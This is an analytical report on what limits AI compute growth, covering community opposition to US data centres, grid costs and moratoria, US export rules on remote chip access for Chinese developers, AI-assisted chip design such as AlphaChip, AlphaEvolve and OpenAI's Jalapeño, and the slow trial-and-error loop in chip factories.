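Local opposition ended six US projects in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports a later count by the climate company Relae, which found 16 in the third quarter. Data Center Watch, a tracker maintained by the company 10a Labs, gives larger numbers in its *Q1 2026* report (2026) because it also includes delays. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for the second quarter.

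| Count | Period | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relae, cancellations | July to September 2025 | 7 | no figure |
| Relae, cancellations | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch, including delays | all of 2025 | at least 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch, including delays | January to March 2026 | at least 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch, including delays | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

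The $64 billion comes from McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*.

Data Center Watch's count of cancellations fell by 40 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, but opposition may not have weakened. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes state and local governments that restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, and a project that is never proposed can't be counted as cancelled.

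The $198 billion for the first half of 2026 is about 27 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expect to spend on capital projects in the whole year. But the $198 billion includes projects that may still go ahead, and developers would have spent the money over several years, so capacity gives a better comparison. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback*. US data centres would add about 4 to 12 gigawatts a year at recent or planned rates of growth.

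So far, though, the losses have barely affected what companies are building. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks individual data centres, said that in six months it had changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1 per cent for the largest cloud companies' own sites, and by less than 5 per cent for sites that they and others rent. It was disputing claims that half of the year's data centres were late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) had reported one such estimate in February, from the data company Sightline Climate, which warned that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays. Sightline found no sign of construction for up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due that year.

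Opposition could be serious and still leave SemiAnalysis's forecast unchanged. Uptime Institute's *UII Update 472* (2026) points out that cancellations usually come while developers are still buying land or seeking zoning approval. Construction typically takes another 12 to 18 months. A project that a town stopped in the autumn of 2026 would probably not have opened before 2028, so the effect on compute has yet to show.

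Refusals by communities and governments could slow AI progress noticeably but not dramatically. If they removed a quarter of each year's new capacity and developers found no other sites, the world's compute would grow 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.6-fold. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, AI would then advance about a sixth more slowly.

### One project withdrawn, another built

In Wake County, North Carolina, a developer applied to build a 250-megawatt data centre, enough to power nearly 150,000 H100 chips with their cooling and networking. Residents worried about its water use, its effect on air quality and higher costs. They organised protests and petitions and spoke at public meetings. Changes to the local zoning rules then delayed construction, and the developer blamed them when it withdrew its applications, according to a second article in Fortune (2026). The protests may well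 have influenced the decision too.

Delay can be enough to stop a project when the developer has to deliver computing power by a certain date, because the customer can rent that power somewhere else. The opponents therefore didn't need a final refusal.

Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. Developers have also started to sue over refusals, with some success, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed*. A local vote against a project is therefore a poor guide to whether it will go ahead, particularly when the developer can afford a long legal fight.

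### Who pays for the grid

A regulated utility that builds power lines or substations for a data centre generally recovers the cost through the rates it charges, so households cover part of it unless regulators make the data centre pay. Lorraine McAvoy, a Wake County resident, asked local reporters, "When they make infrastructure improvements, who does that cost go to?" and answered that it goes to the utility's customers. Data centres can also raise the price of power itself when generation is scarce.

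But a data centre can also lower other customers' bills by sharing costs that they already pay. Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and its grid costs $1 billion a year, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 250-megawatt data centre running constantly would buy another 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours. The table shows the effect on a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year if all customers pay the same rate. The costs are invented.

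| Extra grid cost per year | Data centre | Grid charge per kilowatt-hour | Change in the household's yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | opens | 9.0 cents | −$98 |
| $219 million | opens | 10.0 cents | none |
| $400 million | opens | 11.5 cents | +$148 |
| $400 million | never opens | 14.0 cents | +$400 |

Households fare worst if a utility builds infrastructure for a data centre that never opens, which is a real danger when developers pursue more sites than they need.

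The effect on bills is hard to estimate precisely, but utilities' spending plans give a rough idea of its size. Utilities intend to spend $1.4 trillion on the grid by 2030, largely because of data centres, according to The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects*. If financing and depreciation cost a tenth of that each year, and households paid a little over a third of the annual cost, roughly their share of US electricity use, the average household would pay about $400 more a year. Data centres will probably add much less than this to households' grid charges, because utilities would have replaced some of the equipment anyway and data centres will pay part of the cost. The estimate excludes any rise in the price of power.

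Regulators can protect households with a special tariff for very large customers, under which the data centre pays for its own connection and promises a minimum payment for a number of years, whether or not it uses the power. In the example, a guaranteed $400 million a year would remove the increase in both of the last two rows. However, such a tariff does not relieve a shortage of generation, and it protects households only if the customer can still pay when its business does badly.

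A developer can also generate power on site, which reduces the need for new lines and can resolve the dispute over electricity bills. But gas turbines expose neighbours to noise and air pollution, which can start a new dispute over air quality. A site that keeps a grid connection as a backup also still needs the utility to reserve capacity for it.

### Polls, elections and moratoria

In a poll by the research service Heatmap Pro, a majority of Americans said they would "strongly" oppose a data centre near their home. Nine months earlier, the public had been roughly evenly divided. The Next Web also cites a Gallup figure of 70 per cent opposed.

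Voters have opposed data centres at the ballot box as well as in opinion polls. On 3 November 2026, they decided 41 local measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and others banned them entirely. In Wisconsin, one measure requires voters' approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. The one exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

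*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the votes to anger over utility costs and pollution. The votes probably overstate national hostility to data centres, because such measures reach the ballot where opponents have organised. Some were only advisory, and a town's ban leaves a developer free to try another county.

State governments can do more. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the state's utility regulator for the first time since 1996. Data centres' effect on utility bills had become a major issue in the previous year's elections. The state's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, wants to pause data centre construction, as does Maine's, Hannah Pingree. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, Ruddock (2026) describes these results as part of a wider defeat for the industry but accepts that one issue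 rarely decides a statewide race.

New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on certain data centre permits in June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms, *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*). In July, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that stops environmental permits for projects of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, while the state writes common standards (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). A 50-megawatt site could run about 29,000 H100s.

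Maine's legislature also passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, Newsday reports. Pingree may decide differently. By early 2026, politicians of both parties had proposed statewide pauses in 14 states, according to Data Center Watch.

A pause in one state mostly moves data centres elsewhere. Binder argues that competition will keep governments from stopping the build-out, which is plausible while many places still want the projects. November's votes weaken this argument because it assumes that states want to attract data centres. If enough states with land and spare power preferred not to have them, developers would have to build in more expensive places or abroad.

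### What supporters offer

Supporters of data centres point to jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax. A large site can pay a lot of tax while adding few children to local schools. But many of the jobs end when construction does, and states often give up some of the tax to attract the project. Ruddock cites research by the watchdog group Good Jobs First projecting that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost nearly $3.3 billion.

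The gains and losses also fall on different people. Property tax goes to the local government that hosts the site, while the utility can pass grid costs on to all its customers. A county may therefore reasonably welcome a data centre that its neighbours have good reason to oppose.

Supporters also argue that if American communities refuse data centres, companies will build them elsewhere, and the United States could lose its lead in AI. This assumes that compute largely decides who leads. The US government acts on the same assumption when it withholds advanced chips from Chinese companies.

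### Withholding compute from Chinese developers

The United States has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. When it announced the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote access should not let companies get around limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

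Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of calculations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, which gives it a score of about 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold.

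That is very little compute for a leading developer. With 750 H100s, Meta would have needed more than four years to train Llama 3.1. A company also can't easily get around the limit by renting a little at several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that work as a linked system.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3.

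Moonshot could therefore be a natural experiment in how well researchers cope with fewer chips, but learning much from it would take careful measurement. Research slows by half when a company loses 79 per cent of its experimental compute under Greenblatt's weights, or 71 per cent under equal weights and the elasticity from US manufacturing. Outsiders would need to know Moonshot's losses very precisely to tell these estimates apart. Releases could also be delayed because the final training run takes longer on fewer chips, even if research continued at its old pace.

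A delay at Z.ai, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chips. The company missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. The new rule could push the launch into 2027. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times as large. If so, the company has made up for some of its missing compute with better software.

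Chinese models were not far behind when the rule arrived. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured how long open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, took to match earlier leading scores. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 93 days on 3 December 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had estimated a gap of about four months in September, using METR's data on task length.

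If effective compute at the frontier grows about twelvefold a year, a gap of 93 days means the Chinese model has a little over half the effective compute of the leader. Years of export controls evidently didn't keep Chinese companies from getting that close. Access to chips also doesn't explain the whole gap between developers. Amazon has no trouble buying chips, but its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

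The small gap doesn't show that a company can keep up without compute, because Moonshot had been renting it abroad. Distillation also lets a developer benefit from compute that its competitors paid for, but it works only while someone else is ahead. A Chinese company that had to make the discoveries itself might need far more experiments. The comparison also leaves out the stronger models that American developers have not released.

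Withholding chips from Chinese companies doesn't reduce the world's supply of compute the way a cancelled data centre does. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have begun to approach American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of Nvidia's B300 fell 7 per cent in the weeks after the end of October. If the chips go to American developers, the rule may slow AI progress in China while slightly speeding it up in the United States.

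Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or risk losing future chips. On Moonshot's usual schedule, Kimi K4 would appear around the start of 2027, perhaps too early for the rule to have much effect. If the model after K4 arrives on time, after months with little overseas compute, that will be good evidence that researchers can make up for missing chips. A late release would be harder to interpret, because American companies are also making distillation more difficult.

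## Whether AI can design better chips and run data centres better

A company that can't get more chips or permission to build another data centre can still try to get more computation out of each chip and megawatt. AI already helps engineers design chips and writes some of the software that assigns work to the machines in a data centre.

AI does this kind of work best when a program can quickly score each attempt, because the AI can then make thousands of attempts and keep the best. Only some steps of chip design can be scored quickly.

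### How engineers design a chip

Engineers begin with the chip's architecture. They decide which calculations the chip should do fastest, how much memory it needs and how to connect its parts. They can test a plan in a software simulator. OpenAI's simulator for its own chip comes within 5 per cent of measured performance, according to *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026). But no simulator can predict which AI models people will be running when the chip goes into use, perhaps two or three years later.

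Next, the engineers describe the logic in register-transfer level (RTL) code, which sets out how data moves and changes at each tick of the chip's clock. A synthesis program turns the code into a circuit and estimates its area, speed and power use. This is quick for a small block, so an AI system can try many versions of the same adder or multiplier.

In verification, engineers check that the circuit does what the specification requires. A program can sometimes prove that a rewritten block always gives the same answers as the old one. For a whole chip, engineers also have to run simulations, which find only the errors that the test cases trigger. ChipAgents, a company that sells AI tools for this work, estimates that verification takes about 60 per cent of engineering effort and RTL another 25 per cent, according to 虎嗅网's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese article written for investors. The two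 steps can take 12 to 14 months of a roughly two-year design cycle.

The next step is physical layout, in which software places every block and cell on the chip and routes the wires between them. Checking is much slower here because one round of feedback can take days, and a circuit that looked better after synthesis is often no better once laid out. Tape-out follows, and a mistake found after it can delay the chip by months and cost $10 million or more to correct.

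### AlphaChip and its critics

In 2021, Google researchers published a method in *Nature* for macro placement, the part of physical layout that involves deciding where on the chip to put large blocks such as memories. The positions of these blocks constrain the placement of the smaller cells, the wiring and signal timing. Google later named the method AlphaChip.

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. It places one block at a time on a grid. After the last block, another program fills in the small cells, and the layout receives a score:

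score = −(wire length + λ · congestion + γ · density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wiring is, density measures how tightly the cells are packed, and λ and γ set how much each affects the score. Shorter wires and less crowding give a higher score. The program then adjusts its choices and tries again.

The program gets its score only at the end, so it has little information about which placements helped and needs many attempts to learn. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first method to treat placement as a reinforcement-learning problem but criticises this inefficiency. The score is also only a stand-in for a layout's real speed and power use, which engineers learn after later design stages. *DiversePlace* (2026) therefore proposes keeping a varied set of good layouts to test later, instead of only the one with the highest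 score.

The *Nature* paper reported that the method took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human engineers in power use, performance and area. Google has used it in several generations of its TPU chips.

Outside researchers couldn't reproduce the advantage. In tests published in 2023, a group at the University of California, San Diego, often got better layouts from simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes and mostly keeps the ones that help. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), a later version of that work, strengthened the annealing method and used a commercial design tool to measure power, performance and area after wiring, so the comparison no longer depended on the stand-in score.

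Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the critics had not run the method properly. AlphaChip is supposed to train on other chip blocks before it lays out a new one, but the critics started it from scratch each time. The reply compares this to judging AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, by a version that had never seen a game. It adds that the critics used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience and half as many graphics processors, and stopped training too early.

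The two sides even disagree about whether Google's public code supported this practice stage, known as pre-training. Cheng and colleagues have since tested the version Google released as AlphaChip, including with further training on new blocks. They still consider it an open question whether pre-training works as described and whether AlphaChip works on larger designs. *Nature* examined the criticisms and did not retract the paper, but published an addendum in 2024.

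Both sides could be right. Google can pre-train on its own past designs, which outsiders can't see, so the method may work well for Google and less well for others. Google's continued use of it suggests that it is at least good enough for real chips, but not that it beats the best alternative. Placement is also only one step within layout, and cutting it to six hours would not shorten the year or more that a team can spend on RTL and verification.

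### AlphaEvolve and the machines Google already had

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator that can score any new version. Language models propose changes, and the system compiles and scores the results. It stores the best correct versions in a database, from which the next round starts, and keeps some variety there so that it doesn't get stuck refining one idea.

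*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes three uses of AlphaEvolve inside Google. One was to improve Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines. A poor match wastes capacity, for example when a machine has no memory left while its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve found a simple formula for rating how well a job fits a machine, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources.

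AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel used in training Google's Gemini models. A kernel is a small program that performs one demanding operation on a chip, in this case multiplying large matrices. The chip has to split the matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a better way of choosing the tiles, which made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average. Google said this cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent speed-up saves about 19 per cent of the time spent in the kernel, so the kernel must have taken about 5 per cent of training time.

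For the TPU, AlphaEvolve found redundant logic that designers could remove from an arithmetic circuit that they had already optimised heavily.

Gains like these raise the amount of compute once but don't make it grow faster. Google can keep its 0.7 per cent gain as it adds machines, but can't recover the same idle capacity twice. With the world's compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a 0.7 per cent gain equals less than three days of growth.

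The gain from using chips more efficiently is also limited by their maximum speed. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 used about 40 per cent of that speed. If software could raise this to 100 per cent, the same chips would do 2.5 times as much, though this is impossible in practice because chips sometimes have to wait for data. The world's supply of computing power grows by the same factor in about eleven and a half months. A better algorithm can get round this limit by needing fewer calculations, but that gain belongs to the software loop.

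Gains from improving other parts of a data centre are limited too. In 2016, DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. If cooling takes 10 per cent of a site's power, a 40 per cent cut frees 4 per cent of the site's power for chips, and eliminating cooling altogether would free only 10 per cent.

Operators might gain more by setting aside less power for each chip. OpenAI rates its Jalapeño chip at 700 watts but measured no more than 550 watts of sustained use. Software that could safely hold every chip to 550 watts would let an operator run 27 per cent more of them on the same supply, counting only the power the chips use. Few sites will have that much unused power, and an operator can make this gain only once.

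The largest recent gains have come on new hardware. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that AI-written kernels for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions by human experts. Shan and colleagues saw the Jalapeño chip's throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks. Software for a new chip has had little time to mature, so the early improvements are probably the easiest.

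### Jalapeño, a chip that exists

Companies announced several AI-designed chips in 2026, but most of them exist only as designs.

| Design | Intended use | What AI did | Manufactured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Jalapeño | running large models in data centres | improved circuits, wrote software | yes, samples work in the laboratory |
| AMD's leading graphics processor | data centres | rewrote the logic of some blocks | AMD has sent some changes to the factory |
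| Architect Labs' Redwood | robots, drones and other devices | logic, verification and software | no, it runs on an FPGA |
| Architect Labs' Frostbite | general-purpose computing | architecture through to layout | no |
| Ricursive Intelligence | not announced | not applicable | no chip announced |

Jalapeño is an inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom, which handled the silicon implementation and networking. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that samples were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power.

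虎嗅网 puts a typical design cycle at 18 to 24 months, so OpenAI's count of nine months implies a saving of 9 to 15 months. Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to the middle of 2024 and count about 16 months from the first hiring to tape-out in November 2025, which reduces the saving to 2 to 8 months. They accept that AI helped, but also credit heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team. When the companies announced the chip, Tom's Hardware found it unclear how extensively they had used AI.

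OpenAI has since said that its engineers began using AI to redesign the chip's arithmetic circuits in early 2025, starting with GPT-4o, a weak model by current standards. One new multiplier took up 15 per cent less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's findings. OpenAI estimates that AI's changes shrank the vector units by 13 per cent and the matrix units by 10 per cent, and says tests on the finished silicon confirmed the improvements. Shan and colleagues put the reduction for the vector units at 8 per cent.

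Those savings explain only a small part of the chip's performance. Making matrix units 10 per cent smaller leaves room for at most 11 per cent more of them. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell chips at peak throughput. Most of that advantage must come from other sources, such as newer memory and an architecture that moves data less. AI may have helped engineers explore such options, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

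The comparison with Blackwell also makes Jalapeño look better than it should. Shan and colleagues think it should be compared with Nvidia's newer Rubin, which uses the same generation of memory and is already shipping. They found that Jalapeño did more work per megawatt than Rubin did in its July results, and about the same amount per dollar. OpenAI supplied all the figures for Jalapeño. The analysts watched some of the tests in person but have not seen results on long agent tasks, which strain a system more.

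Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the chip isn't designed for training models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia. Jalapeño could run many more artificial researchers, but it wouldn't directly add chips for the training runs in their experiments. It would help those experiments indirectly if it let OpenAI move Nvidia chips from serving customers to research.

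### Improving a design that experts had already refined

OpenAI's work on AMD's leading graphics processor, which it described in November 2026, is a better test of AI's skill because the models started from blocks that AMD's engineers had already optimised. According to 凤凰网, the models rewrote the register-transfer-level (RTL) code for important blocks and improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14 per cent. OpenAI says this took less than five months and would normally have taken about a year.

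AMD has included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture. The 14 per cent is the best result for any single block, so the processor as a whole will improve by less. Blocks of AMD's next leading general-purpose processor improved by single-digit percentages.

OpenAI also tested its models on two small open-source processors, scoring 9,881 runs. On one processor, GPT-6.2 Astra's average score for improving the existing design was about twice GPT-6 Astra's. All five models scored higher when they wrote a new processor from a specification than when they improved an old one. But a model writing from scratch could leave out features such as performance counters and some instructions, which saves area without making a better product. As with AlphaChip's wire length, a design can get a good quick score without being what engineers want. OpenAI plans to add stricter requirements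 and to check timing after synthesis.

OpenAI is working with Synopsys, one of the three companies that dominate chip-design software, to train a model that operates professional design tools directly. If this works, AI could test more of its designs against slower, more reliable checks.

### Redwood and Frostbite

Redwood shows how little human labour some designs may need. According to Architect Labs, the start-up that built the AI system, two architects wrote a specification and the system then produced the RTL, verification and software in under two weeks. The company says the system can usually regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of a change to the specification, except where design tools take longer to process the whole chip.

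Redwood runs language models on an FPGA at 250 megahertz, which is good evidence that its logic works. But an FPGA comes ready-made, so Redwood's designers could skip the physical layout, the stage where feedback is slowest. Redwood's advertised performance per watt is 3.4 times that of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, but the Redwood figure is a projection, while the Nvidia figure was measured on a real product. The comparison is also weak evidence about data-centre chips, which are much larger and need fast connections to memory and to each other.

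Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a project that went further, from a new architecture to a layout file that a factory could use. Frostbite is a general-purpose processor built around interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph. It computes by rewriting connected pairs of nodes. The pairs never overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order or all at once. In one small search problem, 3,183 rewrites needed 262 successive steps, so about 12 could run at the same time on average.

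Architect Labs reports that a processor designed by AI agents achieved 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core, averaged over 25 test programs. The agents had tuned the design on ten of those programs. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) points out that the figure for the other 15 was 3.83 times. If both figures are simple averages, the figure for the ten tuned programs was about 5.7 times, so some of the headline gain came from tuning the design to those programs.

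A 3.83-fold advantage would still be remarkable, but the test conditions favoured the design. The comparison core executes instructions strictly in order, while the fastest server processors reorder them to save time. Three of the test programs were 64 times smaller than usual, which probably suits a design that relies on small local memories. The results also predate manufacturing, and a physical chip could use more power or run more slowly.

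James, a writer for Tom's Hardware, describes a similar case. An agent built by Verkor turned a 219-word specification into a processor layout in 12 hours, but again no physical chip was made.

Ricursive Intelligence has the most direct link to the earlier research, since members of the AlphaChip team founded it. 虎嗅网 reports that it raised $300 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $4 billion. So far it has released a language model. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says a variant of the model powers its chip-design platform and that developing it cost $32 million. The model's good results on coding tests are relevant, because RTL is code, but they don't show that it can design a competitive chip.

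### If design took two months instead of twenty

Suppose AI cuts the design stage from 20 months to 2. That is longer than Architect Labs says its system took with Redwood, but the two months include physical layout. Another company, Cognichip, claims it can reduce months of work to days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*.

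The Jalapeño chip taped out in November 2025, and the first chips reached the laboratory about six months later. OpenAI plans to begin deployment about seven months after that, by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output towards the end of 2027.

| Stage | Slow design, in months | Fast design, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 20 | 2 |
| Manufacture of the first chips | 6 | 6 |
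| Testing and preparation for use | 7 | 7 |
| **Total until first deployment** | **33** | **15** |
| Increasing production | 12 | 12 |
| **Total until most chips arrive** | **45** | **27** |

Making design ten times as fast, so that it takes two months instead of 20, brings the chip 18 months sooner. The wait for the first deployment falls by only a little over half, and the wait for most of the chips by 40 per cent. Cutting design further, from two months to two days, would save less than two more months.

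AI might shorten some of the fixed stages. Within two months, OpenAI got three models running on Jalapeño that it had not planned to run there, with AI writing much of the software. Better verification could also catch errors that would otherwise force a team to send a corrected design through the factory, which takes months each time.

The effect of faster design on long-run progress depends on whether each design has to wait for the last one. Suppose manufacturing takes six months, testing takes another three, and engineers cannot start on the next generation until both are done. Suppose also that each generation does 1.5 times as much work per watt. If design takes 20 months, each generation takes 29 months and efficiency rises 18 per cent a year. If design takes two months, each generation takes 11 months and efficiency rises 56 per cent a year. If design were instant, efficiency would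 rise 72 per cent a year.

In practice, companies overlap their chip generations. OpenAI says its second-generation chip is already deep in development and its third is taking shape, although the first isn't yet in service. Faster design would help such a company more by letting it decide later what each chip should do, when it knows more about the models the chip will run, than by producing more generations. The 1.5-fold gain per generation is also optimistic if a generation takes only 11 months, because part of the usual improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which faster design doesn't speed up.

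### Faster design, less power and more wafers

If chip efficiency normally improves by 26 to 40 per cent a year, an 18-month head start would make the chips on sale at any given time 1.4 to 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise be. Like recovered idle capacity, this is a one-time gain, because a company that has cut design to two months has almost no design time left to save.

Better performance per watt helps most where electricity is scarce. Shan and colleagues say that data-centre power, rather than money or floor space, currently limits OpenAI. A new site whose chips do 1.5 times as much work per watt is as useful as one with 1.5 times the power. Older sites benefit only when their owners replace chips that still work.

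If the factories are full, though, saving power may bring little extra compute. The total obeys a simple limit:

compute = the smaller of (wafers · work per wafer) and (power · work per watt)

Suppose there are enough wafers for 100 units of compute but only enough power for 80, so the total is 80. A chip design that does 50 per cent more work per watt raises the power limit to 120, but the wafers still allow only 100, so total compute rises by 25 per cent.

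Jalapeño illustrates the difference between a limit on electricity and a limit on wafers. Its main die, the piece of silicon that does the calculations, can perform 13.4 thousand trillion 4-bit calculations per second. A Rubin die of similar size, made with the same TSMC process, can perform 17.5 thousand trillion. By that measure, a wafer of Jalapeño dies provides about a quarter less computing power than a wafer of Rubin dies. But Jalapeño uses less power, 700 watts against 900 to 1,150 for each Rubin die, and OpenAI designed it to work closer to its maximum speed. It may therefore suit a company short of electricity better than one short of wafers.

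Smaller circuits let each wafer yield more chips, but so far AI has shrunk the blocks it redesigned by around a tenth, and whole chips by less. Better design can't increase the supply of memory either, and Jalapeño needs the latest high-bandwidth memory, which is already scarce.

Custom chips can let a company buy more compute with the same budget. Shan and colleagues attribute part of Jalapeño's low cost to replacing Nvidia's profit margin with Broadcom's smaller one. If AI makes chip design cheap enough for many more companies to try it, Nvidia will face more competition on price. But the new chips would mostly need the same TSMC factories, so designers would compete for a wafer supply that none of them can increase. AI could add to that supply only by helping to build factories or to improve the manufacturing process, which requires experiments on real wafers.

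## Whether fast trial and error can speed up factories and laboratories

Quick scoring helps AI in software even more than in chip design. A coding agent can run a test, read the error and try again hundreds of times in an hour. Mathematics can work similarly, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, some with Lean proofs. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to 机器之心's Chinese report on an interview with Liam Fedus, *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026).

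Fedus helped create ChatGPT and later co-founded Periodic Labs, which builds laboratories where AI can test its ideas. He thinks coding agents improved so quickly because a program could check their answers. In materials research, few answers can be checked this way. Published measurements are noisy, papers leave out details that affect the outcome, and researchers rarely publish failed experiments. In his view, even a superintelligent system that had read everything would need an experiment to choose between several possible explanations.

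Chips and power equipment are no easier, because no program can predict with certainty how many good chips a changed manufacturing step will yield, or whether a new alloy will crack after years in a hot turbine. According to 虎嗅网, trial and error gets slower and more expensive the closer it comes to the real world.

Some prominent engineers think AI can change this. Jeff Dean, formerly of Google, co-founded Discovery Loop in 2026 to "automate the experimental loop" across science and engineering, as Jacobs and Dean wrote in the company's announcement. It will start with machine-learning research, where feedback is quick and the company can be its own first customer. FutureSearch forecast that if Discovery Loop focused on chip design, it would have a 28 per cent chance of a recognised breakthrough by the end of 2028. The forecast was 25 per cent if it focused on materials and scientific tools,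 and 12 per cent for medicines, which need slow laboratory and clinical tests.

### Four rounds a year

The next table shows how many trials fit into a year if each one can start only after the previous one's result is known. The wafer figure uses Epoch AI's assumption of about 12 weeks in the factory, and the other times are round numbers.

| Trial | Time for one | Trials a year | Time for 40 in a row |
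|---|---|---|---|
| Software test | 1 second | 31.5 million | 40 seconds |
| Circuit simulation | 6 hours | 1,460 | 10 days |
| Check of a chip's layout | 3 days | 122 | 4 months |
| Wafer through a leading-edge factory | 3 months | 4 | 10 years |

A company can also run many trials at once. Suppose engineers want to find the best temperature for a process to within a thousandth of the possible range, and each trial shows only whether the temperature was too high or too low. If they run one trial at a time, each result halves the remaining range, so they need ten rounds. Running nine trials at once, spaced evenly across the remaining range, cuts it to a tenth each round and reaches the same precision in three.

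| Trials at once | Rounds needed | Total trials | Time at three months a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 months |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 months |

Running trials in parallel saves time in a chip factory, but cutting the time tenfold takes about a hundred times as many wafers. When several settings affect one another, testing every combination in parallel quickly becomes impossible. Ten values for each of 11 settings make 100 billion combinations, so engineers have to learn from one batch before they choose the next. No wafer is finished in less than three months, however many the factory starts at once.

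Parallel trials are most useful for measuring small effects. Suppose 80 per cent of a factory's chips work, and a change might raise that to 80.5 per cent. Detecting the difference reliably takes roughly 100,000 chips made with the change and 100,000 made without it, or about 3,300 wafers in total at 60 chips per wafer. A factory that makes 100,000 wafers a month produces that many in a day. A pilot line that makes 1,000 a month would need more than three months, on top of the wait for the first wafer.

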